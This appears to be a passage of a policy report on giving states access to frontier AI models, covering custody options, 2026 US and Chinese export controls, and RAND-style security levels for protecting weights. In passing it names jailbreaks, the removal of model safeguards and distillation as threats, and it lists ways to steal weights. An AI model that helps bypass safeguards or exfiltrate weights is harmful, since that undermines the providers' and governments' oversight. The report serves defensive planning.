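| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
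| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that persists after it should have ended | Medium | – | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

"High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without this access, "medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how bad the result would be. For example, queries are rated "high" for safety bypass and reading the internals is rated "high" for theft, but a provider can recover from a jailbreak much more easily than from a stolen model. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision.

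Combining the framework's columns gives risk ratings for the three forms. Hosted access corresponds to the queries column. A sealed deployment adds access to the infrastructure, which raises credential compromise and persistence from medium to high. Full custody combines all four columns, and if each risk takes its worst rating, every risk is high except capability reconstruction, which is medium.

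The analysis by Hurel and colleagues applies imperfectly to states because they wrote it for outside evaluators of closed models and left out regulators and law enforcement. An evaluator is usually a small organisation with a contract and an end date. A state may want the model indefinitely, is hard to sue, and has an intelligence service that might want the weights for itself. The "medium" rating for theft through the computing infrastructure is probably too low when the recipient owns the building and can take the machines apart.

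Hurel and colleagues assume that the developer runs the machines, and they make it responsible for every technical control they recommend, from protected memory to login details that expire automatically. In a sealed deployment the recipient must share this work, and under full custody it must do nearly all of it. Other recommendations carry over with little change, such as the rule that an evaluator must pass a security assessment before it gets access. States could also adopt the advice on breach notification and dormant accounts as it stands, since unused accounts are as dangerous in a ministry as in a laboratory.

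### The recipient's case for holding weights

Woodward and Rogoyski base their argument on the fact that hosted access can end without notice. When a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning or contractual remedy. Ordinary continuity plans had not covered a working supplier withdrawing its models on its government's orders, and a customer's contract cannot prevent a supplier from obeying such orders.

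Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. They think trust is a bigger problem with AI, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government.

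They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open model as a fallback. Organisations should also store the fallback's weights themselves, own enough hardware to run it, and regularly practise switching over. Governments should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Using suppliers from different producing countries is hard, since Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China as producers in practice, and few allied defence ministries will rely on a service run from China.

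The evidence for this is a single episode, as the paper acknowledges, and international access to the more widely used of the two models returned within three weeks. The paper argues that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works. That seems right, and three weeks is a long time for an agency to go without access while it is under attack.

Even so, the argument does little to support a request for custody of a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend falling back on an open model, which a state can download without anyone's agreement. It will be less capable than the best closed models ("a floor, not parity", in their words), but it would keep essential work going. A sealed deployment would serve this purpose poorly, because a government that can order a company to close accounts can also order it to stop releasing keys.

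### The provider's case for the least custody that works

A provider can always move a recipient from hosted access to a sealed deployment, and later to full custody, but it cannot go back once somebody has read the weights. This is a strong reason to start with less access. A year of hosted use also shows whether an agency closes the accounts of people who leave and reports its incidents promptly, which is better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire.

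The yearly risk of theft also depends on how many sites hold the weights. Under the assumptions used earlier, ten recipients with readable weights raise it about tenfold, whereas ten hosted customers add no such sites.

Hurel and colleagues apply a similar principle to evaluators, who should ask only for the access their task requires. But too little access defeats the purpose. For example, a defence ministry gains nothing from a model it cannot connect to the network the model is supposed to protect.

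However, providers are not neutral judges of what a recipient needs. A company earns more from customers who cannot leave. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues warn that powerful states could use access to AI to pressure weaker ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. When a provider refuses a request for more control, the recipient is therefore entitled to a reason based on a particular risk.

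### Which purposes need more than hosted access

A workable rule is to offer hosted access unless the recipient can name a task it would not allow, and then to offer only as much custody as that task requires.

| Purpose | Least custody that serves it |
|---|---|
| Office work, coding and analysis with data that may leave the premises | Hosted access |
| Fine-tuning on examples that the provider may see | Hosted access |
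| Insurance against being cut off | Hosted access, plus an open model stored locally |
| Tests of the model's internal workings | Supervised access on the provider's systems, with no means of exporting the weights |
| Work with data that must stay on the recipient's premises | Sealed deployment |
| Classified networks with no outside connection | Sealed deployment, with a way to release keys inside the network |
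| Operation for days or weeks when links are cut | Sealed deployment, with a key that lasts long enough |
| Operation for many months without contact | An open model if it is good enough, otherwise full custody |
| Modifications that the provider may not see or control | An open model if it is good enough, otherwise full custody |

Classified networks are the clearest case for going beyond hosted access, because a machine with no outside connection cannot send requests to a commercial service or reach the provider's key server. The provider could install a second key server inside the network, in a tamper-resistant case, or staff could carry attestation reports and keys across on a physical drive. Either arrangement weakens the provider's power to withdraw the model, because the recipient controls the building that houses the server and the staff who carry the drive.

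The risk of losing the connection to the provider justifies a sealed deployment only if the work has to continue during an outage. A warship or an embassy may well need to keep working, but a tax office can usually wait a day. The recipient should state how long it needs to operate without a connection, and the provider can set the key to last that long.

Requests to modify a model need the closest questioning because "modification" can mean very different things. Teaching a model an agency's vocabulary takes ordinary fine-tuning, which a provider can offer as a service. If the training examples are secret, the fine-tuning could take place inside a sealed deployment, although Gekker and colleagues note that efforts so far have focused on inference. A recipient needs readable weights only if it wants to change the model in ways the provider may not see or limit, such as removing the model's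 safeguards.

By this rule, the cyber-defence agency has a good claim to its sealed deployment. Its requests would reveal unrepaired weaknesses in government networks, which it has good reason to keep from a foreign company, and an attack might cut its links when it most needs the model. A key that lasts 30 days would cover most such interruptions. The agency doesn't need to read the weights for its task, so a request for full custody should fail, however well the agency guards its building.

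## Obtaining permission to export

Even when a provider and a recipient agree on a form of transfer, a government may have to approve it. This mainly concerns the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. By late 2026 neither had a settled, published rule for exporting closed models. American officials had relied on private letters and requests, while China had a detailed draft rule and required exports to be registered. The two governments also disagreed about whether hosted access is an export.

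### The Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department first put model weights on its export-control list in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers needed a licence to send the weights to almost any country. Companies based in the United States or one of eighteen close partner countries could hold controlled weights abroad without a separate licence if they met the rule's security requirements.

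A threshold based on training operations can require a licence for one model's weights but not another's, even if the two files are the same size and a thief could copy them equally fast. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains the reference model on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4. If all one trillion parameters are active, training takes 6 × 10¹² × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the weights need a licence. If the model is a mixture of experts with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, training takes about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

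The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the rule rescinded, while a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of non-enforcement. The difference has little effect on a provider today, though a government could probably revive an unenforced rule faster than it could write a new one. The general American restrictions on sanctioned countries, blacklisted organisations and military-intelligence users still apply to weights.

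### From voluntary review to a licence in ten days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not create a formal licensing requirement, so a developer can decline. The order leaves agencies to define its central term, "covered frontier model", by 1 August using classified tests of cyber ability.

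On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which led the company to switch off two models, Mythos and Fable. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the host said the letter arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, three days after Fable 5 went live. According to Mondaq, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

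The letter applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. It also applied to sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American law calls this a "deemed export" because it counts as sending the technology to the recipient's country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this rule, out of concern for American businesses.

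These definitions matter for the cyber-defence agency in the earlier example. If its model came under such a letter, a licence naming only the agency might not cover the contractor's engineers. It also might not cover an engineer from a third country, even if he never left the building. The application should therefore name the contractor and give the nationalities of its staff.

The Commerce Department relaxed the requirement two weeks later. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved Mythos for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the requirement for Fable 5. OpenAI was under similar pressure at the time. According to Chatham House's *The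 US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the company agreed to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models after the government raised security concerns.

Fable returned on 1 July, after nineteen days, with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July, so the government had lifted the controls on only one of the two models. The known condition for Fable concerned the model's behaviour and included no requirements for its customers. For Mythos, the government approved individual organisations without publishing how it chose them. A foreign ministry that wanted to qualify for either model therefore had no list of requirements to meet.

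### Access as an export

The letter departed from BIS's earlier legal position by treating remote use of a model as an export. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, say that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server has not received an export if the customer doesn't receive the code or the underlying technology. Cloud companies have built their businesses on that reading. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mondaq takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

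The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule under which BIS can require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Given what the models could reportedly do, that concern had some factual basis. But the rule is about particular countries, and Mondaq found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

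The letter also left unclear what the department was controlling. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, whereas the letter covered models. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The department may have been worried only about the attack code these two models could produce, but on a broad reading of the letter, any company whose foreign customers or employees use an advanced AI service could need a licence.

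Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers under the law. The court may have little reason to decide the question now that Fable, the model Legion used, is available again. Until a court or Congress resolves it, an American provider of hosted access cannot safely assume that the older opinions protect it.

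Sealed deployments can also make it unclear when an export occurs. Under existing American rules, sending properly encrypted technology across a border is not in itself an export if certain conditions are met, but providing the means to decrypt it can require a licence. In a sealed deployment, the encrypted file may arrive weeks before the provider's server releases the key. A cautious provider would obtain its licence before shipping the file, and would treat the first release of the key as the latest time the export could have occurred.

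### Britain's lost access

AISI, the British testing institute, did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, even though it belongs to a close ally and had been testing American models before release for years. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations had access to it.

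Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's account as relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is uncertain whether the request explains Anthropic's earlier decision. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

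According to the official who explained the request to Politico, the White House wanted time to protect American systems before partners received the models. The official did not criticise AISI's security, and AISI could not have shortened the wait by improving its physical security or vetting more staff. A provider that promises a foreign government early access therefore needs a delivery date that leaves time for a domestic review first.

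The administration then reversed its position, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (Reuters, in The Business Times). Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. Spokespersons for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. According to the same article, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models. A developer can do this for a model abroad only if the recipient must first report incidents to the developer.

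The wider American framework is still largely secret. The executive order called for a voluntary process by 1 August to give the government early access to new models, but the White House decided not to publish the result. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release, but objects to a process that depends on discretion. She points out that export rules for encryption and computing hardware have long set public technical thresholds while the government kept its testing methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the level of cyber ability that triggers a review. Organisations on the left and right have asked the White House to release the framework.

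On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal on AISI, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished framework left unclear. Permission to share a model with one British testing body may not extend to an allied defence ministry that wants to use the model in its work.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), opened a public consultation until 15 November and started a temporary registration duty on the day of publication. Exporters need to distinguish the catalogue from the registration duty because they differ in legal force.

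Under the draft catalogue, exporting the core technology of a large model would require a licence if the model passed any one of three tests:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten in mainstream public evaluations

The controlled technology includes weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The model that used the most computation had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models exceeded two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

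The parameter test covers large mixture-of-experts models that a count of operations would miss, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. The ranking can be based on safety performance, training efficiency or how often customers call the model, and the draft does not name a ranking body. The reference model, with one trillion parameters and perhaps 10²⁵ operations, would not meet the first two tests but could still need a licence because of one good leaderboard result.

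Some restrictions depend on a model's training data or use instead of its size. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explained in November 2026 that a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" could need a licence even if none of the data left the country. One exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further safety conditions. Offering a model trained on the more sensitive "core data" as a service would be banned outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery among the technologies that would need a licence. The cyber-defence agency wants a model for this purpose, so a Chinese provider would have to check the agency's intended use as well as the model's size.

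### Service abroad and deployment abroad

The commerce ministry said, in answers to reporters reprinted by the technology news site IT之家, that the need for an export licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an interface, an app or a website needs no licence, because the technology does not move. Installing the model abroad does move the technology and would require a licence. A developer could receive one automatically for installing a model in its own overseas cloud or for making a model open. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

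| Form of transfer | United States, under the June 2026 letter | China, under the draft for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Licence for any foreign person | No licence |
| Sealed deployment at the recipient's site | Licence | Licence |
| Full custody | Licence | Licence, automatic for an open release |

The American letter applied to two models from one company, whereas the Chinese draft would apply to every exporter. The Chinese line is easier to defend if the main concern is losing the technology. The American letter was a response to the harm users could do with the models, and they can do much of it without having the file. China's draft also addresses misuse, but mostly through its separate entries for attack tools and sensitive uses.

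Some boundaries are still unclear. The ministry would exempt "lightweight" deployment on local devices, but it does not say how small a model must be to qualify. Its exemption for services refers to restricted models, so it may not cover models in the prohibited class. The treatment of sealed deployments is also unclear, because the provider keeps control of the key, much as it would in its own cloud, but somebody else owns the machines. The ministry does not promise an automatic licence for them in its answers.

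### What exporters must already do

Registration has been compulsory since 16 October and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that were under way on 16 October, such as a partly delivered model. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is listed.

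Exporters use the form to report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and value. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which might include open releases or code shared within a corporate group. ChinaTalk believes the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a registration scheme.

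Registration does not seem to have stopped ordinary releases. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, and two well-known companies may have found registration easier than a small exporter would.

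The law did not change immediately when the consultation closed. On 17 November, two days after the deadline, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to treat its proposed exemptions as in force. A provider signing a contract now should register if required to and make delivery conditional on obtaining any licence that a final catalogue may require.

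### Permission and readiness

Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, and the government helps to sell the packages it selects. Sellers must include measures to secure the models and must comply with export law, but the founding order does not set a security standard for buyers. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, and not merely approve deals that industry would have made anyway. The government could then require buyers to meet a security standard in return for its support.

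| Measure | Legal position in late 2026 | What it requires of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Not enforced since May 2025 | A base in an approved country and specified security, to avoid a separate licence |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Status as a "trusted partner", with no published test |
| Letters to Anthropic | Fable released in July, Mythos restricted | For Mythos, a place among the approved organisations |
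| Unpublished US framework | In use, contents secret | Unknown |
| Announcement No. 48 | Registration in force, catalogue still a draft in mid-November | Identity, country and intended use, with no security standard |
| American AI Exports Program | In force | No security level in the founding order |

Of the measures whose terms are public, only the Diffusion Rule specified how well recipients had to protect weights, and nobody enforces it. The others mostly determine who may receive a model. Officials may well examine a recipient's security in private before calling the recipient trusted, but a provider cannot rely on an examination it has not seen. An export licence is therefore a minimum condition for a transfer, and the provider still has to check for itself whether the recipient can keep the weights safe.

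## Protecting the weights at the recipient's site

Before a provider can judge a recipient's security, it has to decide which thieves that security must stop. Good locks and passwords will keep out an amateur, but an intelligence service can bribe a technician or use a software flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. RAND (2024) published the usual scale for this, which defines each level, up to SL5, by the attackers it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the work, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies.

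### Choosing a level

To choose protections for the weights, the provider first has to identify the most likely attacker, which depends on the recipient's site as well as the model. Criminal gangs may target any site. Foreign intelligence services are more selective, but if the recipient is a defence ministry, they probably spy on it already, and a frontier model on its servers gives them another reason to. The provider then has to estimate how much damage a theft would do, based on what a thief could do with the model after removing its refusals and how long the advantage would last before open models caught up.

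Each of RAND's five levels corresponds to one of five classes of attacker, so naming the attacker also names the level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login; a log of who opens the weights; software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for login; tests by an outside firm |
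| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate machines with a hardware limit on outgoing data; encrypted memory; a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or a sealed module; armed guards; no one working alone |

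Each security level (SL) includes the requirements of the levels below it. The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because an attacker with a stock of flaws unknown to the defender will get through some of them. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

The provider still has to decide whether to accept a lower security level than the one needed to stop the likely attacker, a decision RAND leaves to others. Suppose a state wants to steal a model, and an open equivalent is due in two months. Theft would give the state that capability only two months early, so the provider might reasonably accept SL3. But if the model can find new flaws in hospital networks and nothing similar is due for release, the provider should require the full level and not transfer the weights if the recipient cannot meet it.

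SL4 is the natural goal for the cyber-defence agency in the earlier example. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to defend against, and an allied government's cyber agency is an obvious target. These states reserve top-priority operations for a handful of targets, and the agency would probably become one only if its model were far ahead of anything the attacker could get elsewhere.

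None of these levels guarantees security. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, and only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority ones. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best attackers. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore informed guesses, and a recipient that meets the same goal by other means has not necessarily failed.

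### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer; a fix had existed for more than two years |
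| Misusing existing logins | 4 | A caller tricks an employee into giving away a password |
| Undermining the login system itself | 4 | A supplier builds a hidden weakness into an encryption product |
| Going around the security system | 3 | A forgotten second copy of the weights sits on a less protected server |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A competitor imitates the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | A receiver picks up signals that the equipment gives off |
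| Physical access | 7 | A visitor plugs in a doctored USB cable, which costs $180 and gives full remote control |
| Supply chain | 3 | An attacker enters through a firm that services the building |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A spy agency gets its own candidate hired |

Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A ministry may have excellent encryption and still have the weights stolen because a researcher left a copy on a test server. An overall security score is therefore of limited use, because a recipient could score well on average and still leave attackers one easy way in.

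The experts also rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. For bribery, amateurs and opportunists score 1 and criminal syndicates score 4. For placing a candidate in a job, syndicates score 1, standard state operations 3 and top-priority state operations 5. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states, so a recipient that has defended itself only against criminals may never have considered them.

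The scores date from 2024 and may now be too low. RAND treated a large supply of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) as something only states had. By 2026 the best models could find such flaws, so some criminal groups may now belong in a higher class. Manufacturers now sell encrypted memory for AI chips, which was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024, but it has the gaps described earlier. The largest addition since 2024 is a separate draft standard for the highest level.

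### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft to address the billion-dollar state attacker described earlier. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft, version 0.1, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a site could meet all its requirements and still fall short of SL5.

The weights sit in an enclave, a separate network that contains only the machines that need them. Each enclave occupies a single building and lies inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Engineers must test code and sign it cryptographically before it can run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments with untested code take place in the larger network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

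Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, and any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

The buildings follow ICD 705, the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive documents. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off. The racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

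Staff fall into five tiers, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background form, and in the top two tiers investigators also interview employees and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Employees in the third tier must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two approvals, one from a custodian.

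Three parts of this plan cannot be hurried. A company has to design shielding into a building before construction. Chips with the security features described earlier take years to develop. Vetting needs trained investigators, legal advice for each country and a supply of people who have already passed. If a recipient starts all this after signing a contract, the model will probably be out of date by the time the site is ready.

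Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several open questions. They ask whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can resist a leading state, even with two encryption devices. They have no reliable way to detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. They have not set the outbound limit, and they doubt whether a company's certification of its own building means much. They also ask how to screen people who are not American citizens, or who work outside the United States, to an equivalent standard, which affects every foreign recipient.

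The draft is also limited as a guide for transfers because it was written for an AI company whose models do much of its research, and which therefore needs to train models and run experiments. A recipient that only runs a finished model needs a much smaller enclave and can do without most of the research network, but it may need a connection to the provider. A sealed deployment that fetches its key over the internet breaks the draft's rule against outside connections, so at this level the key server would have to be inside the isolated network.

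### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft includes a limit on outgoing bandwidth, which slows theft of the weights even when the defenders have not noticed the attack. Because the weights are much larger than the model's answers, a connection can be fast enough to carry the answers but still make stealing the weights very slow. The limit has to apply to the machines that hold the weights. If it applied only to the recipient's internet connection, a thief could first copy the weights to another computer in the building.

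Copying the reference model's 10¹² bytes out of the site takes about 12 days at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second and about 289 days at 40 kilobytes per second. A thief who compresses the file first needs less time. RAND advises setting limits as if the useful part of a model were at most a tenth of its actual size, because models still work well at reduced precision and part of a mixture-of-experts model may be dangerous on its own.

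| Outbound limit | Whole file | Compressed by 80% | A tenth of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 40 kilobytes per second | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 5% of the file per year (about 1.6 kilobytes per second) | 20 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 57 years | 29 years |

The last two rows use limits that RAND gives as examples. The 5% limit is for SL4, where hardware such as a deliberately slow cable enforces it across all outgoing connections combined. The hourly limit is for an SL3 system on which trusted researchers may run any code. At SL5, transfers out of an isolated network are capped at 50 gigabytes a month, so copying out the reference model would take 20 months. For a model of this size, that cap is looser than the 5% limit, but several people have to approve each transfer.

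Text needs very little of this capacity. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second for one user sends 200 bytes a second. A limit of 40 kilobytes per second therefore serves about 200 users at once, and one megabyte per second serves 5,000. Encryption and formatting reduce these user counts somewhat. An agency with a few hundred staff, who rarely all wait for an answer at the same time, could work comfortably within the lower limit, but images, audio and long log files would quickly reach it.

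Under the 5% rule, only eight users could receive answers simultaneously. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would add little security and severely disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less data across the boundary, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or summarising its results.

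A provider can also base the limit on how long a theft would matter. If open models trail frontier models by about six months, the limit should be low enough that copying even a tenth of the file would take six months. That allows about 6 kilobytes per second, enough for 30 simultaneous users. At 40 kilobytes per second, copying the full file would take the 289 days shown in the table, but a thief could copy a version compressed by 80% in two months.

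The bandwidth limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the site also needs searches, disabled ports and guards. It barely slows distillation, because a billion tokens of output take only about 28 hours to transfer at 40 kilobytes per second. Nor does it prevent a user from misusing the model at the site, or an insider from altering the weights. An engineer can also memorize small secrets, such as the model's design. And since the recipient controls the room, its government could replace the slow cable with a fast one. A provider should therefore rely on the limit only to protect a cooperative recipient from hackers and individual traitors.

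### What an accredited ministry already has

Most ministries that would ask for a frontier model already run computer systems that their government has accredited for sensitive work. This is a useful start, because RAND's requirements include American accreditation standards. SL3 includes the rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, SL4 the strictest civilian rules for cloud services, and SL5 protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence. But each standard is one item among dozens, so a ministry that has passed the equivalent national test has met one requirement of a level and parts of several others.

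| Area | What an accredited ministry probably has | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, locked rooms, visitor logs | Power, cooling and shielding for AI servers in a room designed for desks |
| Staff | Government clearances | A short list of people who may touch the weights, and a rule that nobody does so alone |
| Network | Encrypted links, separation from the internet | A hardware limit on data leaving the model's machines |
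| Software | Approved office programs, regular updates | Reviewed and signed versions of the programs that run the model |
| Weights | Encrypted storage | Software that lets people use the weights without being able to read them |
| Response | A team on call for ordinary break-ins | People who have dealt with state hackers, and staff who understand AI systems |

The items are missing because accreditation usually protects documents, which staff need to open and read, whereas hardly anyone needs to read model weights. Even so, RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives full access to the weights. Popular AI platforms would also probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. A recipient with full custody therefore has to replace or restrict tools its engineers like. A sealed deployment spares it most of this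 work because the provider supplies the software.

A government has some advantages over an AI company, because many of the SL5 draft's measures are private versions of things that states already do. A defence ministry can use real security clearances, draw on its own counterintelligence service and sometimes buy encryption equipment that manufacturers are allowed to sell only to governments. A small testing laboratory, by contrast, may know the AI tools very well but rent a floor in a shared building and have no guards or vetting office.

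There is no published total cost for reaching a security level, but the size of the security team gives an idea. RAND suggests at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff at SL3, whichever is larger, and about 100 people at SL4. Assuming each person costs $150,000 a year, that is at least $3.6 million a year for SL3 and about $15 million for SL4, before buildings and equipment. These team sizes are for companies that develop models. A ministry with one model in one room could probably manage with fewer people, especially if it can borrow specialists from a national cyber agency. A laboratory with 40 employees could not hire 24 guards and analysts, and would do better to work on the provider's premises.

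The time needed also varies widely. Most SL2 measures, such as security keys and faster updates, are policy changes that a competent ministry could probably make within months. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years, and the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029 assumes that companies begin now. The institute advises finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, except for slow items, which an organisation in a hurry should start early. The cyber-defence agency would therefore order the shielded room first, even though the password rules are easier.

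### Insiders and foreign contractors

SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. This alone should rule it out for frontier model weights. Background checks can miss someone like the employee who leaked Mistral's model, so a recipient also needs to make copying the weights difficult for people it trusts.

The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance per year of trying to steal them, whether for money, under threat or out of conviction. With 100 people, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is 39%. With 20 it is 10%, and with five it is 2.5%. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others saw no need for that.

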